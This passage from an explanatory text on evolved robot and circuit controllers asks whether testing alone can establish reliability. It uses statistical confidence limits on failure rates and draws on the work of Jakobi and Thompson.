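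A robot's behavior can be hard to predict even from short, accurate code, as with the four rules equivalent to Nolfi's cylinder-finding controller. Because understanding each line isn't enough, a fair test of readability would have people predict how the robot behaves in a new situation or after a change to the code, and would compare their predictions with those of people who had only a network.

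### Is testing enough?

Husbands and colleagues argued that a robust and reliable robot would be an important success even if nobody could understand it. Jakobi's results support this view. The new controller worked under the flashing lamps where earlier ones had failed, and the evidence for its reliability came from trials, not from an analysis of its 47 neurons. Explanations can also be wrong, and only a test revealed the error in the explanation of C2.

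Testing is less convincing when failures must be extremely rare. The 95% confidence limit for dissected circuits, $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$, also applies to the failure rate of a controller that succeeds in all of $n$ independent trials, if the trials are typical of the conditions in which people will use it.

| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
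| 3 million | 0.0001% |

Jakobi's perfect result in the maze is therefore compatible with one failure in 21 trials. Three million trials of 20 seconds each would take nearly two years on a real robot. At the speed of Jakobi's shape simulation, they would take about seven and a half hours, but the limit would apply only to failures in the simulation.

More trials also don't help with conditions that none of them include. Some systems with feedback can behave normally for a long time and then suddenly change, even when their surroundings don't. Evolutionary search is particularly likely to miss this problem because researchers keep tests short to speed up the search. Thompson, for example, tested each candidate for five seconds.

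Analysis of Thompson's chip gave some reassurance that the circuit would not slowly drift into a different mode of behaviour, although its timing mechanism remained unexplained. The circuit returns to the same stable logic state whenever the input is high. With the tones it evolved to distinguish, this happens at least a thousand times a second, so it has little opportunity to drift. Testing could have established this only by running the circuit for a very long time. The analysis gave no reason to expect the circuit to work on another chip, so people would still have to test that.
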